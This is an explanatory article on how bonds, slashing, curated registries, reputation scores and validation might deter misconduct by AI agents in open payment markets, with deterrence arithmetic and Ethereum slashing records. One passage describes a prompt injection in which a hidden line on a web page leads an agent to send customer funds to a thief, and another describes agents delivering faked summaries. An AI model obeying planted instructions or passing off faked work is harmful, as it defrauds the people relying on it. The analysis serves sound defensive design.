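# Do staking, bonding and curated registries police misbehaving AI agents?

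## Bonds, registries and reputation scores in markets for AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as accepting jobs and making payments, with little human supervision. Since 2025, agents have been hiring and paying one another in open online marketplaces, where anyone may register a seller and nobody has to check who runs it. Several of these markets use financial penalties and public records in place of identity checks and courts, and designers have proposed them for others. The main tools are deposits that a program can confiscate, lists that token holders curate, scores computed from customers' ratings, and outside checks of the work. All four are meant to make misconduct expensive for the agent's principal, the person or firm that runs it and keeps its earnings. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports over 160 million agent payments through one protocol, x402,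 in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October, though an identity can be registered without a working agent behind it.

Suppose a law firm's research agent needs summaries of 300 court rulings. It searches a public registry, finds an agent it has never dealt with that offers summaries at ten cents each, and pays $30. The seller might then deliver nothing, or it might deliver 300 fluent, well-formatted summaries written from the case titles without opening the rulings. The buyer knows the seller only by a registry number and a payment address. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) lists what a conventional platform could do about this: suspend the account, keep its history, and require business credentials or a verified means of payment before anyone may sell. A contract might also give the law firm someone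 to sue. In an open market, the seller's principal may be anonymous and may have a replacement agent running the same day.

Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, reported that Cerf, one of the internet's founders, was joining a project to build a durable identity layer that would show who is behind an agent. The tools below are instead designed on the assumption that this will often remain unknown.

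### The four tools

All four usually run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep synchronized so that no single company controls the entries. Anyone can open an account on it without giving a name. A token is a unit of value that the ledger assigns to an account, and a stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold it at the price of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that can hold tokens and pay them out under fixed rules. As Zhang and colleagues explain, each call to a contract takes effect in full or not at all, and carries a fee because every computer in the network has to repeat the work. Designers therefore keep long documents elsewhere and put only a short digital fingerprint of them on the ledger. A contract can check a signature or a balance, but it has no access to information from outside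 the ledger, such as whether a summary was any good. Someone has to supply that information, and the procedure for doing so is called an oracle.

A bond is money that an agent or its principal locks up and forfeits if someone establishes misconduct. Slashing is the confiscation of some or all of the bond under the protocol's rules. A deposit put up by the people who run, check or vote in a system is usually called stake. In a forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the agent-registration standard described below, one contributor proposed a bond for every agent, with sellers locking up more to take on more valuable work. A bad review would open a case before independent validators. If a majority found against the seller, the contract would destroy part of the deposit and compensate the client with the rest. The contributor's main point was that anyone creating ten thousand fake accounts would need ten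 thousand deposits. Bonds also cost honest sellers the return they could have earned elsewhere on the locked money, and Gatta and colleagues include this cost in their model of agent markets.

A token-curated registry is a list whose entries token holders admit and remove by vote, with deposits at risk. In the usual design, an applicant deposits some of the registry's own tokens, and the entry joins the list unless somebody challenges it within a set period by matching the deposit. Token holders vote on each challenge, and a holder's vote counts for more the more tokens they commit. The losing side forfeits its deposit, which the contract divides between the winner and the holders who voted with the majority. In theory, holders will vote carefully because a list that buyers trust attracts applicants, who need tokens to apply, and this demand raises the token's price. The law firm's agent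 could then hire only from a list of legal summarisers curated in this way.

A reputation score is a number computed from feedback on an agent's past dealings. When the score falls, the agent loses work because later customers hire someone else, but nobody confiscates anything from it. Gatta and colleagues separate the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, because a rating of 95 is less informative after three jobs than after three thousand. In their model, an agent gets no work if it has a perfect score but no history, or a long history of the worst possible ratings. They treat the combination of level and maturity as a form of capital that brings its owner future orders.

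Independent validation means that a party other than the buyer and the seller checks the work and publishes a result. A validator can run the job again and compare the outputs. It can check a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output, a technique called zkML. It can rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that signs a statement about the code it ran. It can also give an opinion. One contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum discussion runs a service that scores proposed actions, including its own trading bot's orders, before they go through. Validation does not move money by itself, but a bond contract or a buyer can act on the result.

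### x402 and ERC-8004

The $30 in the example would probably travel by x402. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, a whitepaper from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, took up a code that the web's basic protocol, HTTP, had long reserved for "Payment Required" and never put to regular use. The exchange has four steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a court ruling.
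2. The server answers with code 402, a price and a payment address.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation attached.
4. The server checks the authorisation, submits the payment to a blockchain and returns the ruling.

The protocol requires no account or subscription. The whitepaper's sample prices range from half a cent for classifying an image to ten cents for a court ruling and 50 cents for a minute of computing on a graphics processor. Coinbase has since handed over the protocol. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new x402 Foundation, whose 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and Google, would govern the protocol, which would support cards as well as stablecoins.

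Reppel and colleagues presented irreversible payment as a selling point. Card customers can reverse a payment for up to 120 days, and x402 would free sellers from "chargebacks and disputes". For the law firm, that is a problem. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, examine the three ways of paying that x402 now specifies. The buyer can authorise an exact amount, authorise a maximum and pay for actual use, or deposit money once and sign a voucher for each request. None of these methods cancels the payment if the seller fails to deliver, and any refund is a separate payment. Mohammadkhani and colleagues work for XDC AI, which has its own settlement design to promote, but the whitepaper confirms their account of the basic payment. They also describe add-ons that hold the money in a contract until delivery. A further proposal, ERC-8183, releases payment only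 when an evaluator accepts the job.

x402 can carry the payment, but it doesn't help the buyer choose a seller. ERC-8004 is meant to do that, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) divides the work between the two in much the same way. An ERC, or Ethereum Request for Comments, is a proposed technical standard for applications on the Ethereum blockchain. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft of *ERC-8004* on 13 August 2025 under the title "Trustless Agents". In this field, "trustless" describes dealings between parties who have no prior reason to trust each other. The directory site RNWY lists four coordinators: Marco De Rossi of the wallet company MetaMask, Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation, Jordan Ellis of Google, and Erik Reppel of Coinbase, who is also the x402 whitepaper's first author. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues,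 2026), the standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and reached two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days.

ERC-8004 consists of three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a unique token that serves as its number and points to a file with the agent's name, description and service addresses. The owner can transfer the token, and because feedback attaches to the number, a buyer also gets the agent's record. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity and contrast it with an economic identity, a lasting tie to a person or firm that can bear the consequences. ERC-8004 supplies only a protocol identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* sets a higher standard, under which an agent's identity should link its operator, its model or software version, its authority to spend, its permitted tasks and the evidence of its past behaviour.

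In the Reputation Registry, clients post a number, optional tags for what it measures (such as "uptime" or "success rate"), and a link to a file that may include proof of payment. Under the current rules, as Xiong and colleagues describe them, the contract rejects feedback from the rated agent's own owner and operators. A client can revoke a rating, which flags it without erasing it, and anyone can attach a reply, so a seller could show that it had refunded the customer. An earlier revision, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, also required the agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it, but described this as only a partial defence against spam.

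An agent's owner uses the Validation Registry to request a check, naming a validator and pointing it to the data it needs. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, which it can later revise. Xiong and colleagues had found no working deployment of this registry on any of the three blockchains when they stopped collecting data on 13 May 2026.

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard, deliberately leaves out payments and the formula for turning feedback into a score. It also leaves open who validates, puts validators' pay and any slashing out of scope, and states that the registry cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities are real or harmless. Registration requires no bond or vote, so the standard includes neither bonding nor a curated registry, although a marketplace could build both on top of it. The designers reasoned that protection should grow with the value at risk, from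 ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis, and that people in each market know its risks best. One critic in the *ERC-8004* thread thought even the name claimed too much, arguing that the standard creates a list of service addresses, some of which may have agents behind them.

### Four steps to a penalty

To penalise the summarising agent, someone has to tie the act to an identity, detect that something was wrong, judge the act, and collect the penalty. The seller keeps the money if any of these steps fails.

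The faked summaries are fairly easy to tie to a registered number if the seller signed the delivery or took payment at its listed address. But a contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion pointed out that a registered identity does not establish which principal authorised the action, within what limits, or which code carried it out, all of which a buyer would want to know.

An empty delivery is obvious, but faked summaries are harder to detect because the buyer paid to avoid reading the 300 rulings. It could read ten of them and check their summaries. If the seller had faked every summary, checking one would be enough. If it had faked only 15, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 60% of the time.

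The next step is judgment, which works differently for provable and disputed faults. A provable fault is misconduct that a program can establish from the evidence alone, such as two conflicting signatures. If the seller had to post a fingerprint of its work on the ledger by Friday, a contract could check on Saturday whether it had. A misleading summary is a disputed fault, because a person or another model has to decide whether it misleads. The operator of the opinion service in the *ERC-8004* discussion argued that validators can be objectively slashed for a wrong re-run of a computation but not for a single bad judgment, and that those who deal in judgments should answer for them through a published track record.

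Collecting the penalty is the most mechanical step. A contract can confiscate only what it holds, so it must still hold the bond when the verdict comes. A lower reputation score penalizes a seller later, and only if the seller wants more work under the same identity.

### Five kinds of misconduct

All the law firm's agent sees is a bad delivery. Behind it may lie any of five causes, and they differ in who was at fault and who could have prevented the harm. (One of them, honest error, is misconduct only in the loose sense that the customer has a complaint.)

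The simplest form of misbehavior is fraud by the principal, the person running the agent, who intends to take the money. Gatta and colleagues model a patient version: the seller serves customers honestly until its reputation attracts large sums, takes what they have entrusted to it, and starts again. An identity reset, which economists call whitewashing, means dropping an account with a bad record and returning under a new one.

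When work is poor or faked, the customer receives something worse than the seller promised, such as case summaries written from the titles alone. The principal may have picked a cheap model to save money, or may not know that the agent doesn't read the cases.

An honest error is a wrong result from a seller who did the job as agreed. A developer in the *ERC-8004* thread observed that the same agent will rarely produce the same output when given the same task on two machines. He imagined a top-rated trading agent that has made a 200% profit but loses 20% for its next owner because the market has fallen. In the legal example, the agent carefully reads every ruling and still misstates one.

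In a prompt injection, an attacker hijacks an agent by planting text that the agent will read and mistake for instructions. Suppose the web page for ruling number 212 contains a hidden line telling any AI system to send its funds to a certain address, and the summarising agent, which holds customers' deposits, complies. The transfer on the ledger carries the agent's own valid signature. Under one draft in the *ERC-8004* discussion, agents would declare their input sources and label data they read from the blockchain.

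Collusion occurs when parties that the system relies on to be independent work together. The draft standard *ERC-8294* gives the example of a single validator who takes a bribe from, or conspires with, the agent under review. The validator would then certify the faked summaries. A seller can also invent the other parties by using Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as independent participants. For example, the seller could pose as forty satisfied law firms and give the summarising agent forty perfect ratings.

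## How large a bond must be to deter cheating

The usual starting point is the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated an offender as someone comparing prospects, who commits the offense if he expects more from it than from using his time and money some other way. Suppose the offense brings in Y, the courts convict with probability p, and a conviction costs him the equivalent of f. If U is the value he places on a sum of money, his expected utility is

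p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For someone who values a gamble at its average payout, this reduces to Y − pf.

The same reasoning gives a condition for bonds. Let G be what a seller gains by cheating instead of doing the job honestly, and p the probability that the market catches and punishes the cheating. Punishment costs the seller its bond, S, and the profit it would have made on future business, V. On average, cheating changes the seller's position by G − p(S + V), so it stops paying when

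S + V ≥ G/p

Suppose the law firm wants a bigger job, a $9,000 review of a whole archive. Honest work would cost the seller $8,000 and faking it would cost practically nothing, so G is $8,000. The firm pays by x402 and cannot reverse the payment. The market punishes half of such fakes, so p is 0.5 and G/p is $16,000. The seller expects $2,000 in profit from later customers, which covers part of that. The bond has to cover the other $14,000, which is more than the price of the job.

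A p of 0.5 isn't especially pessimistic. If attribution, detection, judgment and collection each succeed 84% of the time, all four succeed about half the time. The bond grows quickly as p falls:

| Chance of punishment | S + V needed | Bond needed if V = $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8,889 | $6,889 |
| 50% | $16,000 | $14,000 |
| 25% | $32,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $78,000 |

Becker pointed out that catching offenders is expensive, while raising a fine costs little. If offenders are neutral about risk, a government could save money by convicting very few of them and imposing huge fines. (He also cited state data on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the size of the punishment, which in his model implies that offenders like risk.) A bond market can't save money by catching fewer cheats and raising the penalty, because every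 honest seller has to put up the bond in advance, whereas honest people don't pay fines.

A seller with $14,000 locked up will want to use it for more than one job, and an agent can work for twenty customers at once. If the seller fakes all twenty reviews, it saves $160,000. Its bond and future business are worth only $16,000 together, so it gains $144,000 even if punishment is certain. If the fakes are either all punished or all missed, with a 50% chance of punishment, the bond and future business (S + V) must total $320,000 to deter cheating, which requires a bond of $318,000. That is $15,900 per job, up from $14,000, because the seller can lose its future business only once.

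Independent checks by the twenty customers would help, since at least one of them would almost certainly catch the seller. If a single proven fake forfeits the whole bond, a bond of about $158,000 is enough. But the original $14,000 bond is too small once the seller has two jobs. Faking both gains the seller $16,000, while a 75% chance of losing $16,000 is an expected loss of only $12,000. A contract could count a seller's open jobs and refuse any that the bond doesn't cover, though it would miss jobs that customers paid for directly.

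### What bonds cost honest sellers

If the seller could earn 10% a year elsewhere, locking up $14,000 for a two-week job costs it about $54. Holding the bond for six months, in case faults take time to surface, costs $700 of the $1,000 profit it would make by doing the job honestly.

Wrongful slashing can cost more. If judges wrongly find against 2% of honest sellers, an honest seller loses an average of $280 of its bond per job. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, which depends on how much cheating raises a seller's chance of punishment. Suppose the market punishes 50% of cheats but also 10% of honest sellers. Cheating then raises the chance by only 40 percentage points, so S + V must be $20,000 and the bond $18,000. An honest seller would expect to lose $1,800 of its bond on a job that earns it $1,000, so honest sellers would leave unless prices rose.

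Large bonds also shut out newcomers who do good work but have little money. The nearest evidence comes from blockchains that require stake from validators, the operators who check and record transactions. Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner (2024), in *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*, compared seven of these networks. Cardano, Cosmos and Solana had no minimum stake, while Ethereum required 32 of its own coins, worth about $70,000 on average between 2021 and 2023. Across the seven, harsher slashing and longer minimum lock-ups were associated with a smaller share of coins being staked. The networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot establish the cause. Ethereum attracted plenty of stake even while validators could not withdraw it, though demand for staking there rose once they could.

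### Stake, lock-up and probation

A market can ask for a smaller bond if honest sellers have more future business to lose. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, worked out how to combine a bond with that potential loss. The model covers networks in which independent providers use their own equipment to supply storage, wireless coverage or computing. Each provider posts a stake. In every period it chooses whether to do the full work, and then passes or fails an audit. A provider that fails loses some or all of its stake and goes on probation, earning less until it passes enough audits. If a provider asks to leave, its stake stays locked for a set number of periods.

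Qazi divides the gain from each kind of cheating by the amount it raises the chance of failing an audit. The largest result, over every way of cheating and every condition the provider might face, is the "deterrence ratio", written Γ. It plays the part of G/p. Providers comply if

λS + δΦ ≥ Γ

where λ is the fraction of the stake that a fail forfeits, Φ is the smallest loss of future earnings that a fail causes at any level of standing, and δ is a discount for having to wait. Auditing half as often doubles Γ. Two side conditions also have to hold: providers must earn enough to stay even while on probation, and quitting to return under a new identity must cost more than it saves.

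In Qazi's numerical example, honest service costs a provider 10 units per period, the provider could earn 2 elsewhere, Γ is 20 and the stake cannot exceed 10. The stake therefore supplies half of the deterrence. The threat of probation has to supply the rest, which requires paying providers in good standing 10/0.95, or about 10.5 units, more than those on probation. Pay on probation must be at least 13.5 to cover the work, the outside option, the idle stake and the occasional wrongful slash. A provider in good standing therefore earns about 24 units per period for work that costs it 10. The network's customers or token holders have to fund the extra pay that allows the bond to be smaller.

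Qazi finds that a long probation on flat, low pay does little to deter cheating, because a provider at the lowest rate gains almost nothing by passing its next audit. If the top and bottom rates are fixed, the largest raise should come after the first pass, and a single probation level does at least as well as several.

The lock-up makes it harder for a provider to escape probation by quitting and re-registering, because it must post a second stake while the first is still frozen and gives up what the frozen money could have earned. Qazi shows that this may not be enough, since stakes and lock-ups can raise the cost of returning only so far. The model also assumes one identity per piece of hardware. That may suit a wireless hotspot with a built-in key, but one server can run any number of agents, and ERC-8004 doesn't tie a registration to a machine.

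The assumptions about detection matter even more. Qazi assumes that auditors report truthfully and leaves it to other mechanisms to ensure that they do. Every profitable way of cheating must also raise the chance of failing an audit, even when the provider disguises it as well as possible. If one doesn't, no stake will deter it under a pass-or-fail system. If cheating raises the chance only slightly, S + V must be very large. For example, if honest reviews of the archive fail 5% of audits and faked ones fail 6%, S + V would have to be $800,000 when G is $8,000.

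For this reason Qazi treats computing jobs checked by sampling, including running AI models, as the hardest case. The more closely a cheaper substitute imitates the promised model, the larger the required penalty becomes, without limit. Cryptographic proofs of storage are among the easier cases, because a provider that has thrown data away will almost certainly fail the test, so a modest stake is enough.

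The model also leaves out gains that grow with a provider's standing, so it doesn't cover the patient fraud that Gatta and colleagues model. Qazi tests none of this on data. He describes substantial cheating on both Helium, a wireless network whose hotspots vouch for one another's coverage, and Filecoin, a storage network that slashes collateral.

### Burning the bond or paying the victims

Once a contract has taken the bond, it can destroy the money ("burn" it) or give it to whoever was harmed. Both deter the seller equally, provided it really loses the $14,000. Becker noted that a fine costs society very little beyond the expense of collecting it, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. If the bond is burnt, however, the customer, here the law firm, receives nothing.

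The prospect of getting money back also gives customers more reason to read the summaries and complain, which raises p, but it encourages dishonest customers to complain about good work, which raises the rate of wrongful slashing. The seller can pose as a victim too. If a contract divides a $14,000 bond equally among everyone who files a claim, a seller with 20 real victims can invent 180 more and recover 90% of the money, reducing its penalty to $1,400.

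*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) proposes a way to decide in advance who gets paid after an attack on a blockchain itself, in which validators sign two conflicting versions of the ledger. Its authors work at EigenLabs, which builds staking systems. Existing systems burn the stake of validators who do this. Under STAKESURE, the protocol sets aside a fixed share of each stake as insurance. Users who would lose money in an attack, such as an exchange that pays out dollars against a deposit of tokens, bid for coverage in an auction, and validators collect the premiums. If an attack happens, the insured users receive that share of the attackers' stakes.

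The auction is held two periods before coverage starts, so attackers cannot undo the insurance purchase along with everything else. It also reveals information that designers would otherwise have to guess, because a user who knows how much it could lose has a reason to buy that much coverage. If demand exceeds the available stake, premiums rise and attract more stake.

Deb and colleagues still burn the remaining share, for two reasons. Small users may not bother to insure themselves, and an attacker could profit from robbing them if the stake went only to the insured. An attacker could also hold most of the stake and buy up all the insurance, so that the slashed money would return to it as payouts. Only the burnt part is a certain loss to the attacker. A market for agents that paid out 80% of each bond would therefore need a $70,000 bond to guarantee a $14,000 penalty.

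STAKESURE can pay claims without a judge because double-signing is a provable fault, but it could not do so for misleading summaries. Whatever the payment method, customers cannot receive more than the contract holds, so twenty customers sharing a $14,000 bond would each get $700 towards a review that cost them $9,000.

### Losses larger than the bond

The gap between $14,000 and the customers' losses affects how the seller behaves beforehand, as well as how much the customers recover. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause accidents costing more than they own. Someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 will treat it as a liability of $30,000, because that is all anyone can collect. Such people engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care when they do.

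In the model, a party chooses how much to spend on care, x, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). If the harm is h and the party's assets are y, a party that is neutral about risk minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

when it should be minimising x + p(x) × h. With few enough assets it takes no care at all.

"Assets" here means whatever the victim can claim. A court can seize a known firm's bank account and equipment. If the principal is anonymous, the victim can claim only the bond, and a principal worth millions is as judgment-proof as a poor one. An anonymous principal could also lose future business under its current name, but this matters only if starting again under another name is difficult or expensive.

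A small bond can also leave a principal with too little reason to prevent theft by outsiders. Suppose an agent holds $200,000 of customers' deposits, backed by the same $14,000 bond and $2,000 of future business. A prompt injection has a 2% chance of tricking the agent into sending the deposits to a thief, and a $1,000 filter would cut that to 1%. The filter is worth buying because it would save customers an average of $2,000. But it would save the principal an average of only $160, which is 1% of the bond and future business, so a principal who cares only about money won't buy it.

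Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party pays only if it failed to take proper care, because taking care then removes the liability entirely. In the example, a contract that slashes the agent after any theft would need S + V of $100,000 to make the filter worthwhile. If the contract exempted principals who had installed the filter, $50,000 would be enough. A negligence rule can therefore induce care with a smaller bond, but somebody has to establish what precautions the principal took.

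A market could instead require a bond equal to the largest possible loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that this is too high, at least where the aim is to maximise total benefits minus total harm. Setting the requirement slightly below the full harm admits some parties who shouldn't take part, but they have nearly the right incentives and do little damage. It also admits others whose work is worth more than the harm they can be expected to cause, so excluding them would be a loss. The best minimum is therefore always below the full harm, though the result does not establish how far below. It also concerns only the assets a party must own and leaves out the cost of freezing them in a deposit.

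The other remedy Shavell examined is compulsory insurance. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the premium alone is $5,000, so the person must consider more of the risk before starting. Insurance also encourages care if the insurer can observe it and charge careful customers less. Otherwise, coverage weakens the incentive to take care and can be worse than a simple asset requirement. An insurer of AI agents would have to inspect the software and know enough about the principal to price the risk, which an anonymous market was supposed to make unnecessary.

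### Clean-up bonds for oil and gas wells

American oil and gas companies have posted bonds on federal land for decades. Before a company disturbs the ground, it must give the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) a bond to ensure that it eventually plugs its wells and restores the site. If the company goes bankrupt or walks away, the BLM can spend the bond on the work. Bonding should be easier here than in a market of AI agents, because the BLM knows who the operator is and an unplugged well stays where it is.

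The bonds have nevertheless been far too small. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management Should Address Risks from Insufficient Bonds* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the average bond was $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. Cleaning up a well typically cost about $20,000 at the low end and $145,000 at the high end, so the average bond covered about a tenth of the cheaper job and 1.5% of the more expensive one. About 84% of the bonds were probably too small to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered. Those bonds covered 99.5% of the wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Oil and Gas Bonding Fact Sheet* (2021).

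One reason was that a single bond could back many wells. The minimum was $10,000 for all of an operator's wells on one lease, $25,000 for all its wells in a state, and $150,000 for all its wells in the country. An operator with twenty wells in Wyoming could therefore post $1,250 for each, and every new well lowered that amount. The same arithmetic applies to the agent with twenty customers. The other reason was inflation, because regulators had set the minimums in the 1950s and 1960s and never adjusted them. GAO calculated that the original statewide minimum would have been worth almost $198,000 in 2018 dollars. The BLM could demand more from risky operators, but most bonds stayed at the minimum. In an agent market that takes bonds in a volatile token, the bonds could lose as much of their value within weeks.

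Petroleum News reported the auditors' view that an operator may have no reason to clean up promptly if the work costs more than the bond it would get back. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the BLM identified 89 new orphaned wells, which are wells with insufficient bonds and nobody else liable for them. It also estimated that orphaned wells and those at risk of becoming orphaned could cost about $46 million.

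Those 89 wells are a small fraction of the more than 96,000 on federal leases, so small bonds don't lead every operator to walk away at once. Some operators have other assets to protect or want to keep drilling, which V represents in the deterrence condition. But many wells are not yet at the end of their lives, and an operator can leave one idle for years before anyone declares it orphaned. GAO also found shortcomings in the BLM's count. The figures show that the bonds could not pay for the clean-up, but not how many operators would have behaved differently with more at stake.

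In 2024 the BLM raised its bond requirements, increasing the statewide minimum twentyfold to $500,000. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) reported that the BLM's own estimate of the average clean-up cost was by then $71,000 per well. The new minimum would therefore pay for about seven wells, well short of full coverage for a company with dozens.

The increase may not last. In June 2026 the Interior Department, which oversees the BLM, proposed to roll it back (Stevenson, *Interior announces eased requirements for public lands oil drilling*, 2026). Nearly all of the roughly 16,000 public comments opposed the changes, according to a count by an advocacy group that also opposes them (Groetzinger, *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*, 2026). The statewide bond would return to $25,000 (KFGO, *Interior's oil rule changes silence landowners, put land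 at risk, groups say*, 2026). That single bond would cover all of an operator's wells in a state, yet it amounts to about a third of the average cost of cleaning up one well. Shavell's later paper gives a reasonable argument for setting a bond somewhat below the full cost of the harm, but this bond would be far below it.

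## Slashing when the fault can be proved by machine

Conditions for slashing are best on Ethereum. The protocol already holds each validator's stake, identifies the validator by its public key, and punishes only faults that a program can verify. The chance of punishment, p in the deterrence condition, should therefore be close to 1. Validators also have a lot to lose, since they held a record 43.8 million ETH, the network's own coin, at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026).

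### Four offenses and two signatures

Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch. In each slot the protocol picks one validator to propose a block of transactions. Every validator votes once per epoch. A vote, or "attestation", identifies the block the validator considers the latest and links two checkpoints in the ledger's history, an earlier source and a later target. With votes from two-thirds of the stake, the network can treat a checkpoint as final, and an exchange can safely pay out against a deposit recorded before that checkpoint.

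A dishonest validator would like to support two histories at once, one in which it paid the exchange and one in which it kept its money. Without a penalty, signing both would cost it nothing. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter by Benjamin Edgington, lists four offenses, all of which consist of a validator contradicting itself:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot;
- casting two different votes for the same target checkpoint;
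- casting one vote whose checkpoints enclose those of another, such as a link from checkpoint 100 to 105 and a link from 101 to 104;
- voting for two different latest blocks with the same source and target, which the code treats as two votes for one target.

The proof works in the same way for all four:

1. A validator signs each block or vote with its private key and broadcasts it.
2. Other computers on the network keep these messages, and some run software that compares each new message with older ones from the same key.
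3. When the software finds a conflicting pair, it broadcasts both, and a validator whose turn it is to propose a block includes them as evidence.
4. The other validators check that the accused's key produced both signatures and that the messages conflict. If so, the protocol slashes the accused.

Nobody has to decide which message was right or why the validator signed both. The law firm's summarising agent would leave such evidence only if it contradicted itself, for example by signing two different deliveries for the same job. A faked summary carries one valid signature and conflicts with no other message.

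Detection is usually fast. Grandjean, Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer*, examined every slashing up to 15 May 2023 and found that 81% of the violations were detected within ten slots, or two minutes. Their data can't include violations that nobody reported.

The reward for a report goes to the proposer who puts the evidence in a block. The code allows a separate reward for whoever found the evidence, but eth2book explains that the network doesn't use it because a proposer could copy the finder's report and collect the money. Finders therefore work unpaid, which has worked well enough so far because one volunteer anywhere on the network can catch every offender by comparing messages that are already public.

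### Penalties since the Pectra upgrade

The Pectra upgrade of 7 May 2025 (Modali and Natale, 2025, *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*) cut the share of stake that a slashed Ethereum validator loses immediately from 1/32 to 1/4,096. Many descriptions of Ethereum still give the old penalties. For a validator with the standard 32 ETH, the immediate loss fell from 1 ETH to 0.0078 ETH. Pectra also let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH. A validator of that size immediately loses 0.5 ETH, but would have lost 64 ETH under the old fraction, possibly over one configuration mistake.

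Ethereum's *Electra* specification, which covers this part of the upgrade, also sets the proposer's reward at 1/4,096 of the offender's stake, so the entire initial penalty goes to the proposer who reports the offence. An operator with many validators could recover the initial penalty by having one of them report another, much as a dishonest seller could recover a bond by posing as its own victim. Before Pectra, the proposer received a sixteenth of the penalty and the protocol destroyed the rest.

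The slashed validator also has to leave the network, and its remaining stake stays locked for at least 8,192 epochs, about 36 days. During this time it earns nothing for voting and pays the same small penalties as an offline validator. eth2book calculated these penalties at up to 0.083 ETH when there were 500,000 validators, but they shrink as total stake grows and come to about 0.05 ETH at the September 2026 level. At the 2.63% annual yield that EconoTimes reported, the validator also misses about 0.08 ETH in rewards. An isolated offense thus costs a 32 ETH validator roughly 0.14 ETH, less than 0.5% of its stake.

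Halfway through the lock-up comes another penalty, which depends on how many others offended at about the same time. If B is the validator's stake, S the total stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T all the stake on the network, the validator loses

B × min(1, 3S/T)

With T at 43.8 million ETH, a 32 ETH validator would lose the following amounts:

| Stake slashed in the 36 days | Later penalty |
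|---|---|
| 32 ETH (one validator) | 0.00007 ETH |
| 1,248 ETH (39 validators) | 0.0027 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH |
| One-third or more | 32 ETH |

The factor of three follows from the voting rule. Finalizing two conflicting checkpoints requires two-thirds of the stake behind each, so validators holding at least one-third of the stake must have voted for both. At that point 3S/T reaches 1 and the attackers lose their whole stake, about 14.6 million ETH in total. Before Pectra, the code rounded this penalty down to a whole number of ETH, and according to eth2book the result had always been zero. The new calculation keeps the fractions.

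This scale suits Ethereum, where one validator contradicting itself does hardly any harm but a third of them doing so together could wreck the ledger. In an agent market, the $8,000 that a seller gains by faking an archive review doesn't depend on whether other sellers are cheating that month, so a penalty that is tiny for lone offenders would leave most fraud profitable.

### The record so far

Grandjean and colleagues counted 248 slashed validators between the launch of Ethereum's staking system in December 2020 and 15 May 2023. Of these, 230 had cast conflicting votes and 18 had proposed conflicting blocks. The total reached 414 by February 2024, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, and 484 by May 2025, according to Helius' *Bringing Slashing to Solana*.

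On 10 September 2025 the protocol slashed another 40 validators. All of them used SSV, a system that splits the running of a validator among several operators so that no single machine is essential. SSV Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2025) separates two incidents. In the first, a single validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC because something outside SSV had signed a second vote with its key. In the second, a group of 39 was slashed at 13:17. The staking company Ankr, which owned the 39, shut down the operators within half an hour of the alarm. It later confirmed that its staff had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during maintenance, and both copies had voted with the same keys.

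Press reports said each validator lost about 0.3 ETH, or $1,300, and CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* multiplied this to get a possible total of $52,000. The 0.3 ETH figure doesn't fit the new rules, under which the initial penalty is 0.0078 ETH for a 32 ETH validator and would have been 0.49 ETH for the 2,020 ETH validator in cryptonewz (2025), a copy of a CoinDesk report. The initial penalties on 39 validators with 32 ETH each add up to 0.3 ETH, so the reports may have mistaken the total for the individual loss. By contrast, nearly 100 validators at Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000 under the old rules in November 2023.

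According to the same CoinDesk report, Ethereum had slashed fewer than 500 of over 1.2 million validators since 2020. That figure was probably already out of date, since Helius' 484 plus the 40 makes 524. CryptoSlate cited 525 from the data firm MigaLabs. The newest count is 573, or about one validator in 2,000, from Rated Network's *Slashings*, whose entries run to March 2026.

Nearly all of these cases look like accidents. Usually, an operator runs the same keys on two machines, often because the second is a backup meant to keep the validator online. eth2book reports one known deliberate case, in which a proposer attacked a relay, an intermediary that supplies proposers with ready-made blocks. The initial penalty at the time was no more than 1 ETH, so such an attack was profitable if it brought in much more.

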